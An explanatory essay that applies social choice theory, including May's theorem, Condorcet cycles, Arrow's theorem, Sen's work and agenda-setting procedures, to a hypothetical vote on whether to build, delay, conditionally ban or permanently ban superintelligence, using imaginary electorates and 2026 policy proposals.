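# Choosing by vote whether to build, delay, restrict or forbid superintelligence: what social choice theory shows

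## What are the four options, and how can a group compare them?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In 2025 and 2026, politicians, company heads and campaigners took different positions on whether anyone should build it, and some of them want the answer to bind the whole world. Social choice theory is the study of how individual preferences become a group decision, and it can help explain how a worldwide vote on superintelligence could work and how it could go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. In the twentieth century, the American economist Kenneth Arrow generalized it by asking which of all possible voting methods satisfy a given set of requirements.

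A yes-or-no question would miss much of the disagreement over superintelligence, because people who oppose building it today want quite different things instead. At least four options are in play:

- Build: build superintelligence now.
- Delay: wait a fixed time and decide again.
- Conditional: prohibit it until stated conditions hold.
- Never: prohibit it permanently.

Each option has a prominent advocate or near-advocate. The actual proposals fit the four labels only roughly, and the mismatches affect what people would be voting on.

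### Who wants what

US President Donald Trump comes closest to supporting Build. Speaking to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). However, Trump now calls all AI "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so he may not have meant machines beyond human ability. He added that the United States would watch the technology closely, so his position stops slightly short of building at any price. Even so, he would presumably rank Build first, because he wants to win the race and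 rejects international control.

Less than an hour before Trump spoke, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the same assembly for "responsible pacing of AI", Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most concrete proposal for pacing. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that capabilities should grow more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November he added a mandatory wait, in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A company with a new model that has significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a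 wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

This is a particular kind of Delay. The waiting period restarts with each much stronger model, and when it ends, work resumes without a new decision, whereas Delay as defined here ends with a new vote. Amodei (2026) also doesn't want development to stop in the meantime, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

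The wait would also delay superintelligence by less than it might seem to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from models built by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause followed by an international slowdown, and thinks many years are necessary. "Delay" on a ballot paper could therefore mean a few months or a decade, and voters could hardly rank it without knowing which.

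Conditional sets no date for ending the ban. Its best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. A press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full wording. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that stays in place at least until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the plan has "strong public buy-in". Strictly read, the Statement makes both conditions necessary for lifting the ban but leaves open whether they are enough. The ban could end next year if both are met by then, but if they are never both met, Conditional has the same effect as Never.

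The clearest proposal for Never is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to a 3 September press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Act would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a federal regulator had established safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also lists a new cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban, prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, and a US policy of seeking agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to AP's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow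 it down''* (2026).

The pause in the Act ends with an event rather than on a date, so it works like Conditional, but it covers systems short of superintelligence. A voter could easily support the pause or the permanent ban without supporting both. The ban also covers less capable systems than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Sanders and Casar count any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the release that accompanies the Statement reserves the term for AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Act would therefore permanently ban an AI that only matched a capable person at most things, but the Statement's prohibition would not cover it.

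### From positions to rankings

A signature or a speech shows, at most, which option a person likes best, not what else they would accept. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the actor Stephen Fry both signed the Statement, which endorses Conditional, but they might disagree if the choice were between Delay and Never. Bengio spoke, in the quotations that Hardin collects, of what science must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Fry said that there is simply no need to reach for it. Similarly, one supporter of the Act, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told AP that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of endorsing a permanent ban.

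Social choice theory therefore usually starts from a ranking, one voter's order of all the options from best to worst. Four options allow 24 different rankings without ties. A ranking shows which of any two options the voter prefers, but not how strongly. A voter who thinks Build would end in human extinction and a voter who finds it mildly unwise can submit the same ranking, and their ballots then count the same.

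The first example is an imaginary electorate of 100 voters who fall into four groups. The numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not an estimate of what people think.

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Never | Conditional | Delay | Build |
| 28 | Build | Delay | Conditional | Never |
| 20 | Delay | Conditional | Build | Never |
| 17 | Conditional | Delay | Never | Build |

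A sensible person could hold any of the four rankings. The 28 who want to build now, for instance, prefer Delay to Conditional, perhaps because a delay at least has an end date. The 17 who favour Conditional would rather give up superintelligence altogether than build it today.

A group can choose by counting first choices, as most elections do. Under this method, called plurality voting, Never wins with 35, ahead of Build with 28, Delay with 20 and Conditional with 17.

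Condorcet's way was to compare the options two at a time. For any two options, look at which one each voter ranks higher and count heads; the result is a pairwise majority. Conditional against Never goes as follows. The 35 voters in the top row prefer Never. Every other group ranks Conditional above Never, and 28, 20 and 17 make 65. Conditional wins, 65 to 35. Four options make six such pairs:

| Pair | Result |
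|---|---|
| Conditional against Never | Conditional, 65–35 |
| Conditional against Delay | Conditional, 52–48 |
| Conditional against Build | Conditional, 72–28 |
| Delay against Never | Delay, 65–35 |
| Delay against Build | Delay, 72–28 |
| Never against Build | Never, 52–48 |

Conditional beats each of the other options, which makes it the majority winner, or what the literature calls a Condorcet winner. It also has the fewest first choices. Never has the most first choices but loses to two of the other three options by 30 votes.

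The two methods give different results because they use different information. Plurality voting counts only the "Best" column of the table, so it ignores the fact that 65 voters put Never last or next to last. Somebody who wants Never could correctly object that Conditional is a compromise with little enthusiasm behind it, since only 17 people want it most. The rankings can't settle how much that should matter. But if the group chooses any other option, a majority will prefer Conditional and have a reason to try to reopen the question. The majority over Delay is only 52 voters, and if three of them switched to preferring Delay to Conditional, Delay would be the majority winner instead.

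### Why two options are easy

Pairwise votes deserve this much attention because, between two options, the case for simple majority is unusually strong. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it treats all voters equally, so that if two voters swap ballots the result stays the same.
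- Neutrality: it treats both options equally, so that if every voter switches sides the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away, the result never shifts against that option, and if there was a tie, the option now wins.

Only majority rule meets these conditions, as a vote by 100 people between Build and Never shows. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the vote splits 50 to 50. If everyone switches sides, then by neutrality the result must switch too. But the count is still 50 to 50, so by anonymity the result must stay the same. Only a tie satisfies both conditions. If one voter then moves from Build to Never, positive responsiveness breaks the tie, and Never wins 51 to 49. Further votes for Never can't reverse that result. The same argument applies to Build, so the side with more votes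 always wins.

The theorem is also useful to people who don't want majority rule, because it shows what they have to give up. Many people would say that approving something as dangerous as superintelligence should take more than a simple majority. Suppose that prohibition is the default and that replacing it takes two thirds of the votes. In the first example, Conditional would then fail against Never, because it gets 65 votes and needs 67. Such a rule violates neutrality because it favors one option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this can be justified, and compares it to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Whether superintelligence calls for a similar presumption, and in which direction, is a moral and factual question that the theorem doesn't resolve.

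Giving some voters more weight than others breaks anonymity instead. This matters for a world vote, where one vote per country and one vote per adult would probably lead to different results. Social choice theory offers little help in choosing between these at this stage, because it defines a voting rule for a fixed set of voters. The voters and their weights are therefore taken as given here. The method of counting is the same whatever they are, because a country with a weight of three counts in the pairwise sums as three voters with the same ranking would.

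### What a third option changes

If the 100 voters choose only between Build and Never, Never wins with 52 votes. If Delay is added, 17 of those 52 voters prefer it to Never and switch, and 20 of the 48 Build voters prefer it to Build and switch. The first choices are then 37 for Delay, 35 for Never and 28 for Build. No option has more than half the votes, so "the majority decides" no longer picks a winner.

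With two options, the one with the most first choices also beats every rival, but with three or more it may not, as happens once Conditional joins the list and Never takes the lead on first choices. May's kind of argument does not settle which criterion to use. Later theorists have extended his theorem to larger sets of options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one such result that singles out pairwise majority voting and another that singles out plurality voting. Each result follows from different conditions, so choosing between the two methods requires deciding which conditions are right.

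A natural response is to compare the options two at a time, where the case for majority rule is strongest, and build the group's decision from the results. This works well in the first example, where the six results give a single ranking of Conditional, Delay, Never and Build, from first to last. May's theorem doesn't guarantee such a ranking, because it deals with only one pair at a time. For some electorates, the pairwise majorities form a cycle and no option beats all the others.

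## Can majorities prefer the options in a circle, and does Arrow's theorem rule out a cure?

Three groups of voters are enough to produce a circle. The second example is another imaginary electorate of 100:

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Build | Conditional | Delay | Never |
| 33 | Conditional | Delay | Never | Build |
| 32 | Never | Build | Conditional | Delay |

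The 35 expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make everyone richer, so they want it as soon as possible. They prefer Conditional to Delay because they think scientists will satisfy the conditions within a year or two, well before a fixed delay of, say, five years ends.

The 33 also want superintelligence, but only once it is safe. Their second choice is a fixed wait, which at least gives researchers time to work. They think building superintelligence today could kill everyone, so they would rather never build it than build it now.

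The 32 fear concentrated control more than accidents. They want no superintelligence, but if somebody is going to build it, they would rather have many developers compete in the open than have a single licensing authority decide when the conditions are met and who may proceed. So they put Build above Conditional. They put Delay last because they expect a few governments and companies to use the five years to pull ahead, which would lead to the same monopoly sooner than Conditional would, since the conditions might hold them up for decades.

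The six pairwise votes go as follows:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Build against Conditional | Build, 67–33 |
| Conditional against Delay | Conditional, 100–0 |
| Delay against Never | Delay, 68–32 |
| Never against Build | Never, 65–35 |
| Build against Delay | Build, 67–33 |
| Conditional against Never | Conditional, 68–32 |

Build beats Conditional, Conditional beats Delay, Delay beats Never, and Never beats Build, so no option is a majority winner. Whichever option the group picks, at least 65 voters would prefer one particular alternative.

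Each voter's ranking is transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The majority preferences can still fail to be transitive because a different combination of voters makes up each majority. The 35 and the 32 put Build above Conditional, the 35 and the 33 put Delay above Never, and the 33 and the 32 put Never above Build. Each voter is in the majority in two of these three votes.

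Build, Conditional and Never form a circle even without Delay. The economist Eric Maskin used the same three group sizes for candidates X, Y and Z in *The Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2009), and the example here only adds Delay directly below Conditional in each ranking.

Condorcet described the pattern in 1785, and it is now known as the Condorcet paradox. Arrow came across it independently. According to Maskin, he was studying how shareholders could choose a plan when they disagree about which is most profitable, and he assumed somebody must have already noticed the problem. His first paper on the subject, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), illustrates it with three voters choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. Arrow also thought the US Congress had recently shown the same pattern over federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public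 schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

### What Arrow proved

Whether another rule can always turn individual rankings into a group ranking depends on what else we require of it. Arrow set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists in their modern form.

The theorem concerns a fixed, finite set of two or more voters and a fixed set of options. Each voter has a ranking, which may contain ties, and a rule assigns a group result to each combination of rankings. The conditions are:

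- Unrestricted rankings: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Complete and transitive group ranking: the result always ranks all the options, perhaps with ties. If x stands at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x stands at least as high as z.
- Unanimity, also known as the weak Pareto condition: if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
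- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. If two combinations of rankings agree on that pair, voter by voter, then the group results agree on it too.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose preference for any x over any y always puts x above y in the group ranking, whatever the other voters think.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except the requirement that the group ranking be complete and transitive. Arrow's 1950 paper used a slightly different list of conditions, which he called value judgments that people could question.

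### How the proof works

The standard proof first shows that a set of voters who can get their way on one pair of options can do so on every pair, and then that this power must belong to a single person. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Goldman, 1998) reproduces a version by the economist Amartya Sen. The sketch here applies the same idea to the four options.

A coalition of voters is decisive for x over y if the group ranking puts x above y whenever every member prefers x to y, whatever the other voters prefer. By unanimity, all 100 voters together are decisive for every pair.

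**A coalition with power over one pair has power over every pair.** Suppose the group ranking puts Build above Conditional when everyone in a coalition prefers Build to Conditional and everyone outside it prefers Conditional to Build. Now suppose all the members rank Build first, Conditional second and Never third, while all the outsiders rank Conditional first and order Build and Never however they like.

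The coalition's preference prevails, so the group ranks Build above Conditional. Everyone prefers Conditional to Never, so by unanimity the group ranks Conditional above Never. By transitivity, it ranks Build above Never. By independence, that ranking can't depend on where people place Conditional on their ballots, and the argument assumed nothing about how the outsiders order Build and Never. The coalition is therefore decisive for Build over Never.

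A similar argument replaces the first option in the pair. If everyone prefers Delay to Build, and the coalition's preference for Build over Conditional prevails, then Delay ranks above Conditional, and the coalition is decisive for that pair too. Repeating the two arguments shows that the coalition is decisive for all 12 ordered pairs of the four options.

**A decisive coalition always contains a smaller one.** Take a decisive coalition with at least two members and split it into two parts, G and H. Now give everyone the rankings from the second example, leaving out Delay:

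| Voters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Build | Conditional | Never |
| H | Conditional | Never | Build |
| Everyone else | Never | Build | Conditional |

G and H are together decisive and both prefer Conditional to Never, so Conditional stands above Never. If Build also stands above Never, G has got its way against everybody else, because only G prefers Build to Never. Otherwise, Never stands at least as high as Build, so Conditional stands above Build. H has then got its way against everybody else, because only H prefers Conditional to Build. By independence, whichever of G and H got its way would always do so on that pair when everybody else is opposed, and by the previous step it is decisive for every pair.

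All 100 voters together form a decisive coalition. Each split leaves a smaller decisive coalition, so repeated splitting must end with one person, who is a dictator. Eight billion voters would require more splits, but the result would be the same.

The proof shows why changing the method of counting can't entirely remove the problem. Under any rule that meets the other four conditions, the same rankings that make majorities prefer the options in a circle also force the power to decide into smaller and smaller groups of voters.

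### What it costs to drop a condition

Any rule for choosing among Build, Delay, Conditional and Never must break at least one of the five conditions for some combination of rankings. The drawback depends on which condition the rule breaks.

The case for allowing every ranking is that people have to agree on a rule before they know how everyone will vote. With four options and ties allowed, each voter has 75 possible rankings. Arrow accepted that a rule need not cover rankings that people can exclude in advance, and some exclusions solve the problem. If all rankings were single-peaked along a line from Build to Never, majorities could not form a circle. But the 32 voters who rank Never first and Build second don't have single-peaked rankings along that line, and their fear of a licensing monopoly is coherent, so nobody running the vote could fairly throw out their ballots. Agreement about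 some of the options may not help either. All 100 voters prefer Conditional to Delay, and majority preferences still form a circle.

Dropping the requirement for a complete and transitive ranking looks more promising, because a vote needs a winner and may not need a full ranking. The economist James Buchanan objected early on that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow later answered that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path taken. Maskin points out in *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition* that a ranking is also useful as a contingency plan. If Conditional came first and then proved impossible to enforce, the group would already know which option to try next.

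Slightly weaker versions of the requirement don't help much. Suppose only strict preferences must be transitive, so x can tie with y and y with z while x ranks above z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every rule meeting the other conditions then has a set of oligarchs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. When the oligarchs agree, they decide the outcome, and any of them can stop the group from strictly preferring an option that he or she likes less. The least unequal version makes everybody an oligarch. Then, in the second example, the only preference that all 100 voters share is for Conditional over Delay, so Delay would drop out and the other three would tie. In practice, a tie probably favors whatever is already happening, so if companies are already trying to build superintelligence, they would carry on.

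A higher threshold has a similar weakness. If an option needs two thirds of the votes to beat another, Never no longer beats Build in the second example, because only 65 of the 100 voters prefer it. Build is then unbeaten, even though those 65 would rather never have superintelligence than have it now.

Nor does a high threshold always prevent a circle. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, gives the general formula: if q of n voters must agree, and q is less than n, a circle is possible once there are at least 1/(1 − q/n) options. For a three-quarters majority that makes four, exactly the number here. These rankings produce one:

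| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Build | Conditional | Delay | Never |
| 25 | Conditional | Delay | Never | Build |
| 25 | Delay | Never | Build | Conditional |
| 25 | Never | Build | Conditional | Delay |

Build beats Conditional, Conditional beats Delay, Delay beats Never and Never beats Build, each time by 75 to 25.

Unanimity seems the hardest condition to give up, because it excludes two kinds of rule that aren't votes in any useful sense. One fixes the group ranking in advance, for example by always putting Never first, even if every voter wants something else. The other reverses one chosen person's ranking and uses the result as the group's.

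The second example contains one reasonable exception, though. Philosophers call a unanimous preference spurious when people hold it for reasons that contradict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. The 100–0 vote for Conditional over Delay is similar, because the 35 expect the conditional ban to end sooner than a fixed wait would, while the 32 expect it to last longer. At least one group is wrong. If everyone learned how long the conditions would take, the unanimous vote would probably become an ordinary majority, so it is weak evidence that Conditional is the better choice. Many preferences in a vote on superintelligence would depend on forecasts like these.

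The condition against a dictator is the easiest to defend, and it is weak. Maskin notes that a rule giving all the power to two voters would satisfy it. Dropping the condition would end the circle, because one head of government or one company chief could rank the four options and the group would adopt that ranking. But this is hardly a cure for a group that wanted to decide by vote, and it is close to what the 32 fear most.

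### Is independence too strong?

Independence is the most disputed of the five conditions. Here it means the group's ranking of Build against Conditional can't change merely because some voters change their minds about Delay.

Many familiar voting methods break it. One is the Borda count. With four options, it gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. In the second example, Conditional wins with 301 points, followed by Build with 269, Never with 229 and Delay with 201. If the 35 then learn that the conditions will take longer than the fixed wait, and so swap Conditional and Delay, Conditional drops to 266 points and Build wins with its unchanged 269. The group's order of Build and Conditional has reversed, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

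A supporter of the Borda count can reply that the swap contains relevant information. Maskin argues that a voter who ranks a third option between two others is likely to have a stronger preference between those two. That seems right here. The 35 now rank Delay between Build and Conditional, and they prefer Build to Conditional more strongly than before because Conditional would keep them waiting longer. Any rule that satisfies Arrow's condition must ignore this change in strength.

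Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition that removes the impossibility. The group's order of x and y must stay the same if every voter orders them as before and has the same options between them. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), he calls Arrow's version "unjustifiably stringent" and proves that only the Borda count satisfies the weaker one together with several other common requirements.

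Arrow's arguments for independence are not very strong. He imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He argued that the officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and choose from the rest using the remaining rankings. But in this example an option disappears while the voters' preferences stay the same, whereas independence compares cases where preferences differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that the example does not seem to support the condition.

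Arrow later added that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that this doesn't justify ignoring options that are on the ballot. A voter's opinion of Delay is as easy to observe as their opinion of Build. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames the condition on logical positivism, a philosophy that tied meaning to what people can verify, and considers it an unfortunate idea.

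The better argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by fewer than 600 votes in 2000, while nearly 100,000 Floridians voted for Ralph Nader. Maskin thinks Al Gore would probably have won the state comfortably if Nader had not run. The same could easily happen with superintelligence, because opponents of building it now could split their votes among three other options. In the second example, Build has the most first choices, 35, although 65 voters prefer Never to Build. If the group of 33 voters moved Never to first place, Never would win with 65 first choices, even though no one had changed their preference between Build and Never. Maskin's weaker condition still rules out plurality voting, so it keeps much of the protection against spoilers.

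Arrow's version of independence seems too strong as a requirement of fairness, since it excludes information that a reasonable group might want to use. However, positions in a ranking are a crude measure of how strongly people feel. If the ballot split Delay into one-year, three-year and ten-year delays, some voters would rank three options between Build and Conditional instead of one, and their preference between those two would look stronger although their feelings were the same. Asking people directly how much they care would avoid this.

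### Would strengths of preference help?

Sen argued that Arrow's result comes from working with too little information. In his framework, each person i has a number W_i(x) for how well that person would fare under option x. Suppose the numbers for the second example look like this:

| Voters | Build | Conditional | Delay | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 35 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Each of the 33 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
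| Each of the 32 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total for all 100 | 446 | 709 | 439 | 518 |

The individual rankings are the same as before, but the totals rank Conditional first, then Never, Build and Delay. Ranking options by the sum of everybody's welfare is called the utilitarian rule. It can never produce a circle, and it compares any two options using only the numbers for those two, so it satisfies a matching version of independence.

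But it only works if one person's 10 means the same as another's. If it doesn't, we can multiply all the numbers of the 32 by ten without changing their ranking or the relative gaps between their options. The totals become 3,398 for Never, 1,310 for Build, 1,285 for Conditional and 439 for Delay, so Never wins instead. Unless one scale is right, there is no fact about which total is higher. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences can be measured but not compared between people.

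The comparisons don't have to be exact, however. Sen (1999) explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that knowing who would be worse off than whom is enough to use a rule such as maximin, which ranks options by how badly the worst-off person would fare and is related to John Rawls's theory of justice. Rough comparisons of gains and losses can also be enough. In Sen's example, we can accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without a precise scale for everyone's welfare.

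The possibility of extinction makes even rough comparisons difficult. If the numbers have no limits, a few voters can outweigh the rest. One person who gives Build −1,000 would push its total below zero even if each of the other 99 gave it 10. If every voter must instead use a scale from 0 to 10, somebody who expects Build to kill everyone and somebody who merely finds it distasteful can both give it 0, so the scale loses the information that the numbers were supposed to add. Voters would have a reason to exaggerate under either system.

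A deeper problem is that people who disagree about extinction may have the same values and differ only in their forecasts. Suppose two voters both count extinction as −1,000 and safe superintelligence as +100. One thinks building now has a 1% chance of causing extinction, so Build is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 to that voter. The other thinks the chance is 50%, so Build is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. The two would fare the same as each other under either outcome, so adding 89 to −450 averages their guesses about the risk rather than comparing their welfare.

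To measure welfare properly, someone would first have to decide how large the risk is, which is a large part of what the voters disagree about. The Nero example is easy because everyone knows that Rome burned. If everyone knew that building superintelligence now would cause extinction, they could reject it without a precise scale.

Sen also wanted richer information mainly for judging how well a society is doing, and considered voting procedures "entirely natural" for elections and referendums. His work shows that Arrow's theorem doesn't make all collective judgment impossible. An expert body that had agreed on the risks could use his work to compare the four options, but it helps much less with a ballot on which voters report their own numbers.

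Grades such as "good" or "terrible" would be easier to collect, and Arrow said late in life that they allow possibilities his theorem doesn't cover. But voters have to mean roughly the same thing by them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a closely related impossibility result holds if voters' standards may differ widely, as they might well do if "terrible" meant a wasted opportunity to some people and the end of humanity to others.

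### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that any rule meeting the other conditions will fail to produce a consistent group ranking for some combination of voters' rankings. It doesn't show how common such combinations are, and it doesn't predict that majorities will prefer the options in a circle. As Arrow wrote, "the paradox need not occur", and it didn't in the first example. Whether real opinion on superintelligence looks more like the first example or the second is an empirical question.

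A rule breaks Arrow's conditions if it fails on even one set of rankings, so the theorem also doesn't show that every rule fails on all of them. Maskin thinks the theorem "overstates the negative case" because a failure matters less if the rankings that cause it are unlikely. Pairwise majority voting works for many electorates without the group having to sacrifice anything.

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that there is no coherent "will of the people" for a democracy to carry out. His critics replied that circles are rare in practice. Ingham thinks their rarity doesn't matter when the claim at issue is that an election result is legitimate only if it expresses the people's will. That claim is supposed to hold in hypothetical cases too, so one good counterexample is enough to refute it.

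Ingham's counterexample is an election in which voters are well informed, candidates campaign honestly and officials count correctly, but the majorities form a circle. If the people's will means what a majority prefers, every possible winner is illegitimate, because a majority prefers another candidate. Ingham finds this absurd because nobody has done anything wrong, so he rejects the claim about legitimacy rather than the election.

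His argument is convincing, and it limits what the winners of a vote on superintelligence could claim. If voters' preferences matched the second example, supporters of Build could point to the 67 voters who prefer it to Conditional, and supporters of Never could point to the 65 who prefer it to Build, but neither majority would show that the people as a whole had chosen the option it prefers. The losers would need some other reason to accept the result, such as a fair procedure everyone agreed to beforehand.

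## Can the order of the votes decide the outcome?

A group that has agreed to decide by majority vote still needs a way to choose which vote comes first. In parliaments, the speaker or the government may choose, or the options may come up in the order they were submitted. The list of options and the order of voting together make up the agenda, and for some electorates, whoever writes the agenda can choose the result.

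Unless stated otherwise, voters in this section are sincere, meaning they vote according to their real rankings and don't consider what a vote will lead to later.

### When the survivor meets the next option

Under the amendment procedure, voters choose between the first two options on the agenda. They then choose between the winner and the third option, and then between the winner of that vote and the fourth. The US Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use this procedure, according to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015).

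In the second example, where majorities prefer the options in a circle, this procedure can end anywhere:

| Order | First vote | Second vote | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, Build, Never, Delay | Build, 67–33 | Never, 65–35 | Delay, 68–32 |
| Never, Delay, Conditional, Build | Delay, 68–32 | Conditional, 100–0 | Build, 67–33 |
| Build, Never, Conditional, Delay | Never, 65–35 | Conditional, 68–32 | Conditional, 100–0 |
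| Delay, Conditional, Build, Never | Conditional, 100–0 | Build, 67–33 | Never, 65–35 |

In the top row, the most disturbing case, the group adopts Delay even though all 100 voters prefer Conditional. Conditional loses the first vote, before Delay comes up, so the group never votes between the two. Each of the three votes is fair and has a clear majority, so someone reading the minutes would see nothing wrong.

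You can easily find such an order by working backwards from the result you want. Delay beats Never, Never beats Build, and Build beats Conditional, so a chair who wants Delay can put the options in the order Conditional, Build, Never, Delay. An option can win under some order exactly when it belongs to the top cycle, which is the smallest set of options that all beat every option outside the set. Bredereck and colleagues credit this result to the political scientist Nicholas Miller. In the second example, the top cycle contains all four options.

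The chair needs to know roughly how people rank the options, but a decent opinion poll could provide that. Four options can be voted on in only 24 orders, few enough to check by hand.

Choosing the order at random would take this power away from the chair. Of the 24 possible orders, 10 end in Build, 6 in Conditional, 6 in Never and 2 in Delay, so Build would have about a 42% chance of winning. This would be fair in the sense that nobody rigged the order, but it would be a strange way to settle the future of superintelligence.

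In the first example the order makes no difference, because Conditional, the majority winner, wins whenever it comes up. More generally, Vannucci (2022) points out in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* that if the group's ranking is transitive, the order in which options are considered has virtually no effect on the choice. Arrow wanted this independence from the path taken, but it only helps if the procedure compares the options two at a time, and many parliaments use one that doesn't.

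### When voters accept or reject each option in turn

Under the successive procedure, the chair puts one option at a time to a vote. If a majority accepts it, voting stops and that option wins. If not, it is eliminated, and the chair moves on to the next. When only one option is left, it wins without another vote. Bredereck and colleagues list Germany, France, Italy, Spain and about ten other European countries among those that use this procedure.

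A sincere voter here accepts an option only if they like it better than everything still to come. Under that assumption, the order matters even in the first example, which has no circle:

| Order | Votes in favour, in turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, Delay, Build, Never | Conditional 17, Delay 37, Build 48 | Never |
| Conditional, Never, Build, Delay | Conditional 17, Never 35, Build 28 | Delay |
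| Never, Build, Conditional, Delay | Never 35, Build 28, Conditional 52 | Conditional |

If Conditional comes up first, 83 voters reject it because each still hopes for something better, but many of them don't get it. The 28 who want to build now, for example, reject Conditional, then Delay, and end up with Never, which they like least.

The majority winner is guaranteed to win only if it comes third or fourth on a list of four. Conditional wins under 14 of the 24 orders, Delay under 6 and Never under 4. Build can't win under any order, because it loses to each of the others in a pairwise vote. The chair has less power here than in the second example, but can still choose among three very different policies.

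Some parliaments vote on the most extreme option first, a convention that would remove most of the chair's discretion. The rankings in the first example fit on a line running from Build through Delay and Conditional to Never, because every voter likes options less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. If the chair always calls a vote on an option at one end of the remaining line, the group can't reject the majority winner or accept anything else, because a majority can have an end option as its favourite only if a majority also prefers it to its neighbour. Conditional then wins whichever end comes first. The two bad orders in the table both start with an option from the middle.

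The convention doesn't work for the second example, whose rankings fit no such line. There the result can depend on which of several natural questions the chair asks first:

- If the chair asks "Should we build it now?", 35 say yes and the group moves on. A permanent ban then gets 32 votes, and everybody prefers Conditional to Delay, so Conditional wins.
- If the chair asks "Should we ban it permanently?", 32 say yes. The chair then asks about building now, and the same 32 join the 35 because Build is their second choice. Build wins with 67 votes.
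- If the chair asks "Should we settle this for good today?", the 35 and the 32 both say yes, since their favourites are Build and Never. Never then beats Build, 65 to 35.

The last sequence fits neither the amendment nor the successive procedure, as is common in practice. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* notes that much of the theory assumes amendment agendas, whereas legislatures and committees often use other kinds. When it allows every kind of agenda in common parliamentary use, the agenda has more influence on the outcome, even if voters act strategically.

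Bredereck and colleagues searched real-world voting data for voting orders that would make a chosen option win under each of the two procedures, and found that typically none existed. This is reassuring, and it fits the view that circles are rare. But a chair needs only one opportunity, and an average over many elections is weak evidence about a single vote on superintelligence, where people's reasons overlap and conflict in unusual ways.

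### When only one proposal comes to a vote

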